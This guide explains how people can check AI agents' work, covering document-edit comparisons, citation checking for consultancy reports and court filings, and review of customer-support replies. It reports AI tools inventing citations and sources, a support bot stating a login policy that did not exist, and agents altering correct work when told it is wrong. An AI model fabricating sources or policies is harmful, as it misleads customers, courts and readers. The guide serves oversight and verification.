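The reviewer has to check whether the agent made the requested change and whether it changed anything else. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test in which agents edit Word files, scores these separately. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, and a reviewer who sees that the requested change is correct can easily stop there and miss unrequested ones.

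Comparing versions shows that the agent added a reference, but not whether the source exists. The comparison covers only the draft, so damage to other files needs a separate check. When an agent moves sections around or splits a ledger, most of the text may show up as changed, leaving the clerk with nearly as much to read as before.

For a reorganised document, it is better to compare the individual parts, as DELEGATE-52 does. An accounts department could number every ledger entry before the ledger is split. A short program can then check that each number appears exactly once, with the same date, payee and amount, regardless of the order of the entries.

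### Test what must stay constant

A constancy check tests whether an edit changed a property it should have left alone. Software can run the check in seconds after every round and catch some damage that a tired reviewer would miss.

| Document | What should stay the same | Damage the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Number of entries, overall total, total for each account | Two entries in the same account whose amounts have changed places |
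| Contract | Number of clauses, parties' names, dates, sums of money | "May" changed to "must" |
| Report | Headings, figures, quotations, names | A missing qualification, such as "in most cases" |

Totals and counts detect missing content well, but they are weaker at detecting altered content, which caused most of the damage in the Claude models. A contract with a changed payment period, for example, still has the same number of clauses. The program should therefore also list every number, date and name in each version and show the differences. That would show a change from 30 days to 60, but only a full comparison would show that "may" had become "must".

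The clerk has to decide in advance what should stay constant. If the task is to update a report with this quarter's sales, for example, last year's figures should not change. Writing this down takes a minute or two and often makes the instruction to the agent clearer.

The software is also worth testing. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on complex document tasks, damages documents to see whether its grading program detects the damage. An accounts department could do the same with an old report by changing a date, deleting a row and swapping two amounts. If the software reports none of these changes, its approval of the agent's draft is little evidence that the draft is correct.

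### Limit what the agent can change

Comparisons find damage after the agent has done it. A harness can prevent some of this damage by letting the agent change only the passages the clerk has named. For example, the agent can read the whole contract but return only a new clause 3, which ordinary software inserts into the saved original. The agent doesn't reproduce the other clauses, so it can't alter them.

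If the agent must work on the whole file, the harness can compare the text outside the named passages with the original and reject any draft that changes it.

Limiting the kinds of edit a system can make can also reduce unnecessary changes. *RLDE* (2026) describes a text-correction system that can choose only from a fixed set of editing operations. In its evaluation, 12.4% of the system's edits were unnecessary, compared with 22.1% for GPT-4. But its overall quality was slightly lower, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.6. GPT-4 is an old model, and the gap in unnecessary edits may be smaller with a current one.

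The main drawback of a narrow limit is that it can exclude passages affected by an edit. If clause 3 changes the definition of a "business day", a deadline in clause 14 may also need to change. *LEDGER* (2026), a system for editing long documents, tries to find these connected passages before making an edit. A company can get a similar result by having the agent list other passages that may need to change. The clerk then decides whether to add them to the task.

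### After every round, or once at the end

With a document that goes through many revisions, the cost of checking depends on how often someone does it.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agent revises a report in ten rounds. Each round takes 15 minutes of a clerk's time and has a 5% chance of seriously damaging the report. Comparing versions takes 3 minutes after a single round, or 10 minutes if done once at the end.

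Checking after every round takes 30 minutes. On average, the clerk also redoes half a round, which adds 10 × 0.05 × 15 = 7.5 minutes, for a total of 37.5 minutes.

Checking only at the end takes 10 minutes. But if the clerk finds damage from round 4, they may have to redo rounds 4 to 10, because each built on the one before. The clerk has to redo round j if the damage happened in that round or earlier, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^j. Adding these probabilities for all ten rounds gives an average of about 2.4 rounds to redo, or 36 minutes. The total is 46 minutes, so checking after every round takes less time.

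With a 2% chance of damage per round, checking every round takes 33 minutes in total and checking once at the end takes about 26. The two methods take the same time when the chance is a little over 3%. The calculation assumes that the clerk finds all the damage either way and that the repeated rounds go well. This favours the single check, because damage is harder to spot at the end, when it is mixed in with ten rounds of wanted changes. If colleagues or customers use the draft between rounds, the clerk should check each version before passing it on.

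Smaller requests make each comparison easier to read, and models handle them better. In GPT-5.2's single round trips, tasks that involved one kind of operation, such as sorting, scored 94.0 on average, while those that combined five scored 82.6. But splitting a request into five steps gives the model five chances to damage the document. If the losses compounded fully, five round trips at 94.0 each would leave a score of about 73, which is worse than doing everything at once. So smaller steps help mainly when someone checks the document between them.

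When a check finds damage, telling the agent to fix it starts another edit, which can cause further damage. The reviewer may also be mistaken, and agents may damage correct work when told that it contains an error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines this problem. If clause 14 has changed by accident, the clerk can instead copy the old clause back from the saved original.

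## Research with cited sources: consultancy reports and court filings

A clerk who compares two versions of a report can see that an agent has added a footnote, but has to look up the source to find out whether it exists and supports the sentence. Readers usually assume that somebody has done this. In 2025 and 2026, three of the four largest accounting and consulting firms had to answer for reports with citations that apparently nobody had checked, and lawyers made the same mistake in hundreds of court cases.

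### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. It presents the results of KPMG's annual study of customer experience, and one part gives examples of how organisations in various countries use AI. All 45 of the report's citations are in these examples.

In June 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, looked up all 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a paraphrased title, a wrong author or some other false detail, but the investigators could still match them to a real source. The other 12 were too vague or garbled to trace.

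UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London objected that a KPMG report on agentic AI made untrue or misleading claims about their use of AI. KPMG then withdrew the report, according to The Indian Express's *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings about the report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

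GPTZero also rated how well the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's examples. The table combines those ratings with its verdicts on the citations themselves.

| Citation | Source supports the example | Source supports part of it | Source does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have passed four accurate citations that did not fully support the text. One correctly named a FinTech Magazine article about UBS and Microsoft, but GPTZero found nothing in it about software acting as an agent. However, 11 of the altered citations led to a source that did support the example, so the wrong title did little harm.

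Some of the ratings are debatable. GPTZero did not try to check every claim, and it gave one source only partial marks because the source was poor. One unsupported example may just have its footnote two paragraphs too late. Other errors are hard to dispute. KPMG described AI agents that recommend journeys and predict disruptions at the Japanese railway company JR East, but the press release it seems to have cited dates from 2019 and doesn't mention AI.

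### What is known about the use of AI

The claim that an AI tool produced these citations is only an inference. GPTZero argues that a person might get one title wrong but would not consistently paraphrase titles or mistake the subject of an article for its author. Its detection software also rated several of the examples as likely AI-generated. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but GPTZero advertises its citation checker in the same article.

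The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG announced a review and said it expected staff to follow its guidelines on responsible AI use, including having a person check sources, but this was not an admission. The errors are much better established than their cause, because anyone can look up the sources, whereas the organisations concerned are the ones who know what software they use.

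By the time KPMG withdrew the report, its claims had spread to trade publications and a major Czech newspaper. GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. An agent researching the same subject may therefore find a false claim on several websites that all got it from KPMG, and a reviewer could mistake these for independent confirmation.

A month before the KPMG case, EY withdrew an EY Canada report on loyalty programmes. GPTZero counted 16 citations, out of 27 in the report, to sources that do not exist. In 2025, Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report with AI-generated errors. The often-quoted A$440,000 was roughly the fee for the whole report, not the refund. A Deloitte report on health-care staffing for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador also cited research papers that do not exist.

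### Invented cases in court

Courts provide a fuller record of such mistakes, because judges often explain in writing what went wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented content. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US cases, and lawyers for 587.

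In the United States, the first half of 2026 brought more cases than the whole of 2025, 574 compared with 526, according to Legal Reader. This does not have to mean that the pace is still rising. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported that new cases were arriving at five or six a day by December 2025. Between 17 May and 10 October 2026, the database grew by 729 cases in 146 days, or about five a day. If the pace rose steeply during 2025 and then stayed high, 2026 will have a much larger total without any further acceleration. (These are the dates when cases entered the database, and some of the decisions are older.)

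These counts do not give an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

Legal Reader also reports that LawDistrict, a legal services company, analyzed 3,609 errors. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it quoted words that do not appear in the decision. Misdescribed cases are probably undercounted, because an opposing lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for it, but someone has to read a real decision to notice that it has been misdescribed.

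### The danger of an assumed check

In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised to a Los Angeles court for citing nonexistent cases in a dispute over a house fire. The homeowner's lawyer had noticed the problem first. The Los Angeles Times' *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company's filings* (2026) reported that the lawyer responsible had used Irys, an AI product for legal work, and had not checked the citations.

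Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, writes that a lawyer believed the software Irys was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and ran its own citation check. On later review, she found seven nonexistent citations across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and false quotations. Capriel (2026), in *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, reports that a judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar of California.

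Brinsa found a separate citation check in Irys's current documentation. It confirms that a case exists, that its reference is accurate and that it is still good law. It isn't clear whether the lawyer had this function or used it. Such a check might not have caught the false quotations anyway, because it does not compare the quoted words with the decision.

A real connection to Westlaw would not have been enough either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Vaquill estimates that 30 to 40 of the US cases involving lawyers name a product sold to the legal profession.

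A firm can test such a product before relying on it by putting an invented case, a real case under the wrong name and a false quotation into an old brief, then checking which of them the software flags. The software should also record, for each citation, what it compared with what. The reviewer should treat any citation without a record as unchecked.

### How often models get citations wrong

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provide the most direct measurements of invented citations. They gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the output. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

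The earlier GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a document with 45 citations would contain three hallucinated ones on average. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less familiar ones, which take longer to verify. The study doesn't cover any model from 2026, so the current rate may be quite different.

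These percentages leave out real cases that do not support the statement they are attached to. An evaluation published in 2025 included such cases when it tested commercial legal research tools, which search a database before they answer. It found hallucinations in 17–33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, counting both wrong answers and answers whose sources did not support them. Because that figure is a share of queries rather than citations, the share of unsupportive sources cannot be found by subtracting one study's figure from the other's.

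KPMG's report allows that separation, though only for one document. GPTZero could not trace 12 of the 45 citations (27%), and 14 of the 33 sources it did trace (42%) did not support the example they were cited for. GPTZero's automated search had selected the report because its citations looked suspicious, so these percentages are probably far higher than in an average report. They still show that after tracing a source, a reviewer has to check that it supports the claim, which can be most of the work.

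### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find bad citations. They took excerpts from court briefs filed before 2022, when few lawyers could have used AI to write them, and inserted errors into half. They added 300 statements that language models had written about court decisions. GPT-5 then checked the citations and could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions.

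| Error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Over 80% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% |
| A quotation has a word or two changed | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the statement | 83.2% |

Page numbers were difficult mainly because free copies of decisions often lack them. Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with tools and 58.2% without them.

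Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an inserted error. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. For every 100 errors in the documents, GPT-5 would therefore find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20.

Which of these is better depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If a clerk needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, GPT-5's extra 102 or so false alarms take about 510 minutes. GPT-5 also finds about 22 more errors, so each additional error found takes roughly 24 minutes of the clerk's time. That may be too long for an internal memo, but it is worth it for a court filing.

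In a document with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false, since the software would have more correct citations to misjudge. Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener could not find, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% as hallucinated and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. Software is therefore useful for marking doubtful citations for a person to check first, but a failed lookup is a poor reason to delete one.

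### Does the source exist?

A person can check a citation by asking whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether it is strong enough evidence for that claim. One sentence from KPMG's report, checked against the source GPTZero found for it, shows how these questions work.

KPMG claimed that the Austrian electricity company Verbund uses AI agents for real-time analysis as part of an "energy-as-a-service ecosystem". The citation lists Verbund as the author and publisher, July 2025 as the date, and "Qurrent: AI-driven Renewable Energy Systems" as the title.

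The clerk searches for the exact title first, then for the publisher and subject. GPTZero found no document with that title, but it found a 2025 Verbund press release about an investment in the start-up Qurrent. That is close enough to count as the likely source, so the clerk corrects the title and continues.

The clerk has to open the source on the publisher's website or in an independent database, because an agent that invented a source can also invent its text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's summary of the case. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

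Websites move and delete pages, so a dead link does not prove that a source never existed. The clerk can search for the title elsewhere or check the harness's log to see whether the agent opened the page. The harness can help a great deal by saving a copy of every page the agent uses. If the clerk still can't find the source, nobody can check the claim against it, so the claim should not stay in the report with that citation, whether or not an agent invented the source.

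### Does it contain this claim?

The next step is to find the relevant passage and check each part of the sentence against it, such as who did what, when, and how much.

The press release in the Verbund example is about Verbund's venture capital unit funding Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing a platform that uses AI to optimise energy across a grid. KPMG's example names the wrong company and describes an investment as a working system. It also mentions AI agents, weather forecasts, smart appliances and electric vehicles, none of which GPTZero found in the release.

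KPMG also cited a Microsoft article as evidence of AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN. The article contains the word "agents", but according to GPTZero the word refers to people. Searching a source for a keyword therefore won't always show whether the source supports the claim.

Small differences in wording can also matter. In KPMG's report, 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority". In another KPMG report from the same month, 71% considered it "a top investment priority". GPTZero lists this as a suspicious discrepancy but acknowledges that there may be a good explanation. An executive can have several top priorities but only one that comes first, so both figures could be correct if they came from different questions. A clerk who only recognised the phrase could easily attach the wrong figure to it.

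The clerk can check a direct quotation by searching the source for its exact words. This takes seconds and catches even a single changed word, though a line break or a bad scan can make the search miss an accurate quotation.

An accurate version of the Verbund sentence would be: "Verbund's venture capital unit is investing in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing an AI platform to optimise energy use across a grid."

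### Is it strong enough evidence for the claim?

Suppose the agent cites the same press release for the claim that Austrian utilities are turning to AI to run their grids. The source is real and mentions an Austrian utility, AI and a grid, but one company's investment is little evidence of what utilities across the country are doing. A company can also invest in a product without using it. And because a press release is the company's own account, it is weak evidence that Qurrent's platform works, though it is reliable enough for the fact that Verbund announced an investment.

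*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes a similar argument about law. A real citation is not enough to make a legal statement reliable, because a blog post, a dissenting opinion, a lower court's decision and a binding statute justify different kinds of claims.

Claims often become stronger as people or software summarise them. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary of GPTZero's investigation. The summary correctly reports that 5 of 45 citations were accurate, but it states as fact that AI generated the faulty ones, whereas GPTZero had written that it suspected this. A reviewer who checked only the number would have missed the change.

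It therefore helps to check whether the draft keeps words such as "suspects", "may" and "in one case" from the source. The clerk should also check whether the claim covers more people, places or years than the source does. This usually requires some knowledge of the subject, so a junior clerk may need to pass doubtful claims to someone who has it.

Court rules have begun to require parts of this check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal that would have the person who signs a filing vouch for its quotations and its descriptions of what courts decided. A lawyer could meet these requirements and still cite a weak case to support a sweeping claim.

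### The time for 45 citations

With some assumed times per citation, it is possible to estimate how long KPMG would have needed. Suppose a clerk spends 2 minutes looking up each of the 45 citations and another 10 minutes hunting for each of the 12 that turn out to be untraceable. Finding and reading the relevant passage takes 6 minutes for each of the other 33. Judging the strength of the claim takes 3 minutes for each of the 19 sources that support at least part of it. The total is

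90 + 120 + 198 + 57 = 465 minutes

or nearly eight hours.

Checking would take much less time if the agent supplied a working link and the exact passage for every claim. For each citation, the clerk might then need 1 minute to open the source, 2 to read the passage in context and 2 to judge the claim, which comes to 225 minutes, or less than four hours, for 45 citations. The clerk still has to read the text around the passage, because an agent can choose a sentence that means something else in context.

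At $100 an hour, the full check costs $775. Vaquill puts the median amount at $3,000 for US court cases involving lawyers where Charlotin's database records an amount. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000. The check pays for itself if it has a 26% chance of preventing a $3,000 loss, or a 1.4% chance of preventing a $55,000 one. A company's loss could also include the cost of a public withdrawal, which is harder to estimate.

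It makes sense for the clerk to look up all the citations before reading any source closely, and to return the draft without checking further if several are wrong. None of the first 14 citations in KPMG's list was accurate, so someone who started at the top would have found serious problems within minutes. If most of the sources exist, the clerk can then check the claims against them, starting with those that the report's main conclusions depend on.

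When a citation fails, the sentence it supported has to be deleted too, unless the clerk finds another source for it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a US case from 2025, lawyers removed invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill.

Asking the agent to find that source is risky, because it may return whatever looks closest. GPTZero suspects that KPMG's errors began this way, with a research tool that stretched its results to fit a request for examples of AI agents. The clerk can instead give the agent the existing source and ask it to write only what the source supports. For Verbund, the agent would have written about an investment in a Swedish start-up, and KPMG would have needed a different example of an AI agent.

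## Support replies: false answers to customers

KPMG could withdraw its report and look into what went wrong, but a false support reply goes to a single customer. That customer may act on it within minutes by buying a ticket or cancelling a subscription, and the company may never find out why.

### A refund after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel.

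Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave untrue or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

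Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

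The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. They seem to be $20 too low because of two errors in addition. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which comes to $1,640.36, but Rivers put the total at $1,630.36. Rivers also added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 to get $474.23 instead of $464.23.

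Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had taken such care could argue for a different result. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) overstates the ruling when it concludes that it made companies liable for whatever their AI systems tell customers.

AI may not have invented the false refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. An employee may have written the wrong sentence into a script. The customer is misled either way, but the cause matters to a reviewer, who can correct a scripted answer once, whereas a language model may word its answer differently each time.

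In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### A login rule that did not exist

In April 2025, the AI code editor Cursor kept logging out people who used it on more than one device. Some of them emailed the company's support address. An AI bot replied under the name "Sam" that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The email that eWeek quotes described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, but Cursor had no such policy.

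A user posted about the logouts and the reply on Hacker News and Reddit, where other customers believed the policy was real. Programmers often work on several computers, so the policy would have affected many of them, and some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, Cursor took about three hours to reply on Reddit that the policy did not exist.

dev.ua reports that Cursor accidentally logged some users out when it changed its systems to make login sessions more secure. This led several people to ask support the same new question, and the bot made up an answer that it could easily have given to everyone who asked.

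Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI-written replies but kept AI as the "first filter" for email support, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The labels address the complaint that Sam had seemed to be a person, but they don't make the answers more accurate or help customers identify which ones are wrong.

### An offer based on the wrong number

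BMW Toronto had a similar problem in 2026. A customer named Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership and exchanged text messages with "Quinn", who offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. Quinn also made an appointment for that afternoon to complete the sale.

Quinn, a BMW dealership's chatbot, mistakenly offered too much for a used X3. The dealership valued the car at no more than about $20,000. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that an employee later noticed the mistake and called to withdraw the offer. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, the sales manager blamed an employee's miscommunication, which led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership would pay.

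The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it, at an extra cost of about C$7,000. No court ruled on the case. Giacomelli had replied with a slightly higher figure instead of accepting, but a lawyer consulted by CBC thought the appointment gave him good reason to believe they had a deal.

Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the dealership now has only employees present buyback offers and tells customers when they are dealing with AI. Having an employee present the offer would probably have prevented the mistake, because the employee who noticed it afterwards could have compared the offer with the valuation before the customer received it.

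### Who writes and who sends

A company can divide support work between an agent and its staff in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What the person does | How a false answer reaches the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests and a person writes | Writes every reply, using or ignoring the suggestions | The person copies a wrong suggestion |
| The agent drafts and a person sends | Reads every draft, then corrects, rejects or sends it | The person misses the error |
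| The agent sends and people check samples | Reads some of the replies afterwards | Every false answer goes out |

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known evidence on suggested replies. It covers 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which workers could ignore. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

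The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models. The study also has no count of false statements to customers. Its results suggest that inexperienced workers benefit most from suggestions, but they are also the least able to recognise a wrong one.

Reviewing AI drafts does not always save time. In a study at UC San Diego Health (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024), doctors who received AI drafts of replies to patients' messages spent 21.8% longer reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, while the time they spent replying did not change significantly. Medical messages need more care than most questions about a delivery, so a shop might save more time.

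Cursor's chief executive said in December 2025 that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the answers were correct. Unlike customers, employees can also ask a colleague when an answer seems odd.

At the success rate that Li and colleagues measured on retail tasks with simulated customers, Claude Opus 5 would mishandle about 193 of every 1,000 requests. Those tasks required the agent to change records correctly, which is harder than answering a question about opening hours. That failure rate is a good reason not to let an agent process refunds or returns with only a sample check afterwards.

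The number of replies also limits how much review a company can afford. In an illustrative case, a company sends 2,000 replies a day and each support worker has seven hours for them. If writing a reply with AI suggestions takes 5 minutes, the company needs about 24 people. If reviewing an AI draft takes 1.5 minutes, it needs just over seven, but each of them reads about 280 drafts a day. With an error rate of 2%, only five or six of those contain a mistake, so reviewers can easily fall into the habit of pressing send without checking.

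### Route by consequence, then by confidence

To reduce this load, a company can have people review only the replies that could do serious harm. The harness holds those replies as drafts and sends the rest.

| Reply to hold | Example | How software can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund or price | A discount that the customer can claim later | The agent uses the refund tool, or the reply contains a sum of money |
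| Legal claim | An answer to a disputed charge or a report of an injury | Words in the customer's message |
| Account change | A new email address or a cancelled subscription | The agent uses a tool that changes the account |
| Promise | A delivery by Friday | A date or a commitment in the reply |

The harness can detect tool calls with certainty, but it has to use keywords or another model to detect legal claims or promises, and both methods will miss some.

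The software should examine the customer's message as well as the reply. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot can fail to pass on a message that invokes a legal right. The company might then miss a deadline for investigating a disputed payment, even though the chatbot's reply was true.

These rules would have held the replies to Moffatt and Giacomelli for review, because both concerned money. They might well have missed Cursor's reply, because it looked like ordinary technical help. It therefore makes sense to add a rule that the agent may state a company policy only if it attaches a passage from an approved document, which Sam could not have done.

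Some limits should be built into the tools a chatbot uses. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small UK shop's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, after which it generated a coupon code. The story comes from a social media post, so it may not be accurate. Still, a coupon tool that rejects any discount above 10% would prevent such a coupon however long the customer argued.

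Confidence is useful for sorting the replies that remain. It is a poor way to decide which refunds need review, because a model can be confident and wrong. A small probability of error can also matter more than a large one if the loss is bigger. Suppose an answer about opening hours has a 10% chance of being wrong and would cost the company $2 in goodwill, while a promised refund has a 1% chance of being wrong and would cost $800. The expected losses are

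0.10 × $2 = $0.20

0.01 × $800 = $8.00

If a review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, it saves an average of $0.16 on the answer about opening hours and $6.40 on the one about the refund. A system that held only replies with less than 95% confidence for review would hold the answer about opening hours and send the one about the refund.

A company can estimate how reliable a reply is by having the agent answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. If they disagree, a person should review the reply. Agreement is less informative, since the agent can make the same mistake every time.

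The company also needs enough staff to deal with the replies the software holds. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If the same staff handle calls and held replies, they may have to deal with both at once.

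### A reply with its policy attached

The most useful evidence for a person who has to approve a reply is the customer's record and the policy passage the agent relied on.

In an invented example, a UK shop delivers a kettle on 1 September. On 11 October, the customer writes that it has stopped working and asks for a refund. The agent drafts this reply:

> I'm sorry to hear about your kettle. You can return goods within 30 days of delivery. Yours arrived on 1 September, so the return period ended on 1 October and we can't offer you a refund.

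The harness attaches the order record and this passage from the shop's policy:

> If you change your mind, you can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery.

The reviewer makes four comparisons.

| In the draft | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on 1 September | The order record | Correct |
| A limit of 30 days | The policy passage | Correct |
| The limit applies to this customer | The customer's message | Wrong: the kettle is faulty, and the passage is about customers who change their mind |
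| No refund, and no other offer | The customer's legal rights | Incomplete: the customer may be entitled to a repair or replacement |

The passage is real, the date is right and the agent has counted the days correctly. A reviewer who checked only those details would send a reply that wrongly turns the customer away. The Competition and Markets Authority advises businesses to check that an agent's refund decisions reflect the nature of the request and any differences in time limits.

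A better reply would be: "Because your kettle is faulty, the 30-day limit for unwanted goods doesn't apply. We can repair or replace it." The reviewer should confirm that the shop can repair or replace the kettle before sending the reply.

The harness should copy the passage from the current policy along with the sentences around it, because an exception often comes in the next line. A link alone is less helpful. The chatbot's reply to Moffatt linked to the page that contradicted it, and anyone comparing the two would have seen the problem in about a minute.

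### How many sent replies to check

A company can read a random daily sample of the replies that the agent sends by itself. The sample must be larger to detect rarer errors.

If a share p of the replies are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen reply is correct is 1 − p. The chance that all n replies in a sample are correct is (1 − p)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an error, the company needs this to be no more than 5%:

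(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 2%, this is 148.3, so the company has to check 149 replies.

| Error rate | Replies to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. The formula assumes the sample is a small part of all the replies, so a slightly smaller sample is enough for a small batch.

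Routing and sampling together make the earlier workload manageable. If the harness holds 300 of the 2,000 daily replies and each takes 3 minutes to review, reviewing them takes 15 hours. Checking a sample of 149 of the other 1,700 at 1.5 minutes each takes less than four hours. Fewer than three people could do both, compared with just over seven to review every draft.

### What a clean sample leaves open

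An agent may still make errors even if a sample of 149 replies contains none. If 0.5% of its replies are wrong, a sample of that size will contain no errors nearly half the time, even though the company sends eight or nine wrong replies a day.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer finds only 70% of them, a 2% error rate looks like 1.4%, and the company has to check 213 replies instead of 149.

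Errors that cluster in one subject are easy to miss. Suppose 17 of the day's 1,700 automatic replies are about a software fault, and the agent gives the same invented explanation in all of them, as Cursor's bot might have done. A random sample of 149 has about a 21% chance of missing all 17. If the company sorts the replies by subject and reads a few from each, one reply about the fault is enough to reveal the problem. It should start with subjects that have suddenly become more common, because customers may be asking about something the agent has no information on.

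A clean sample also describes only the period it came from. If the company changes its returns policy on Wednesday, Tuesday's sample doesn't show whether the agent will follow the new one. The same applies when the company changes the agent's model or instructions.

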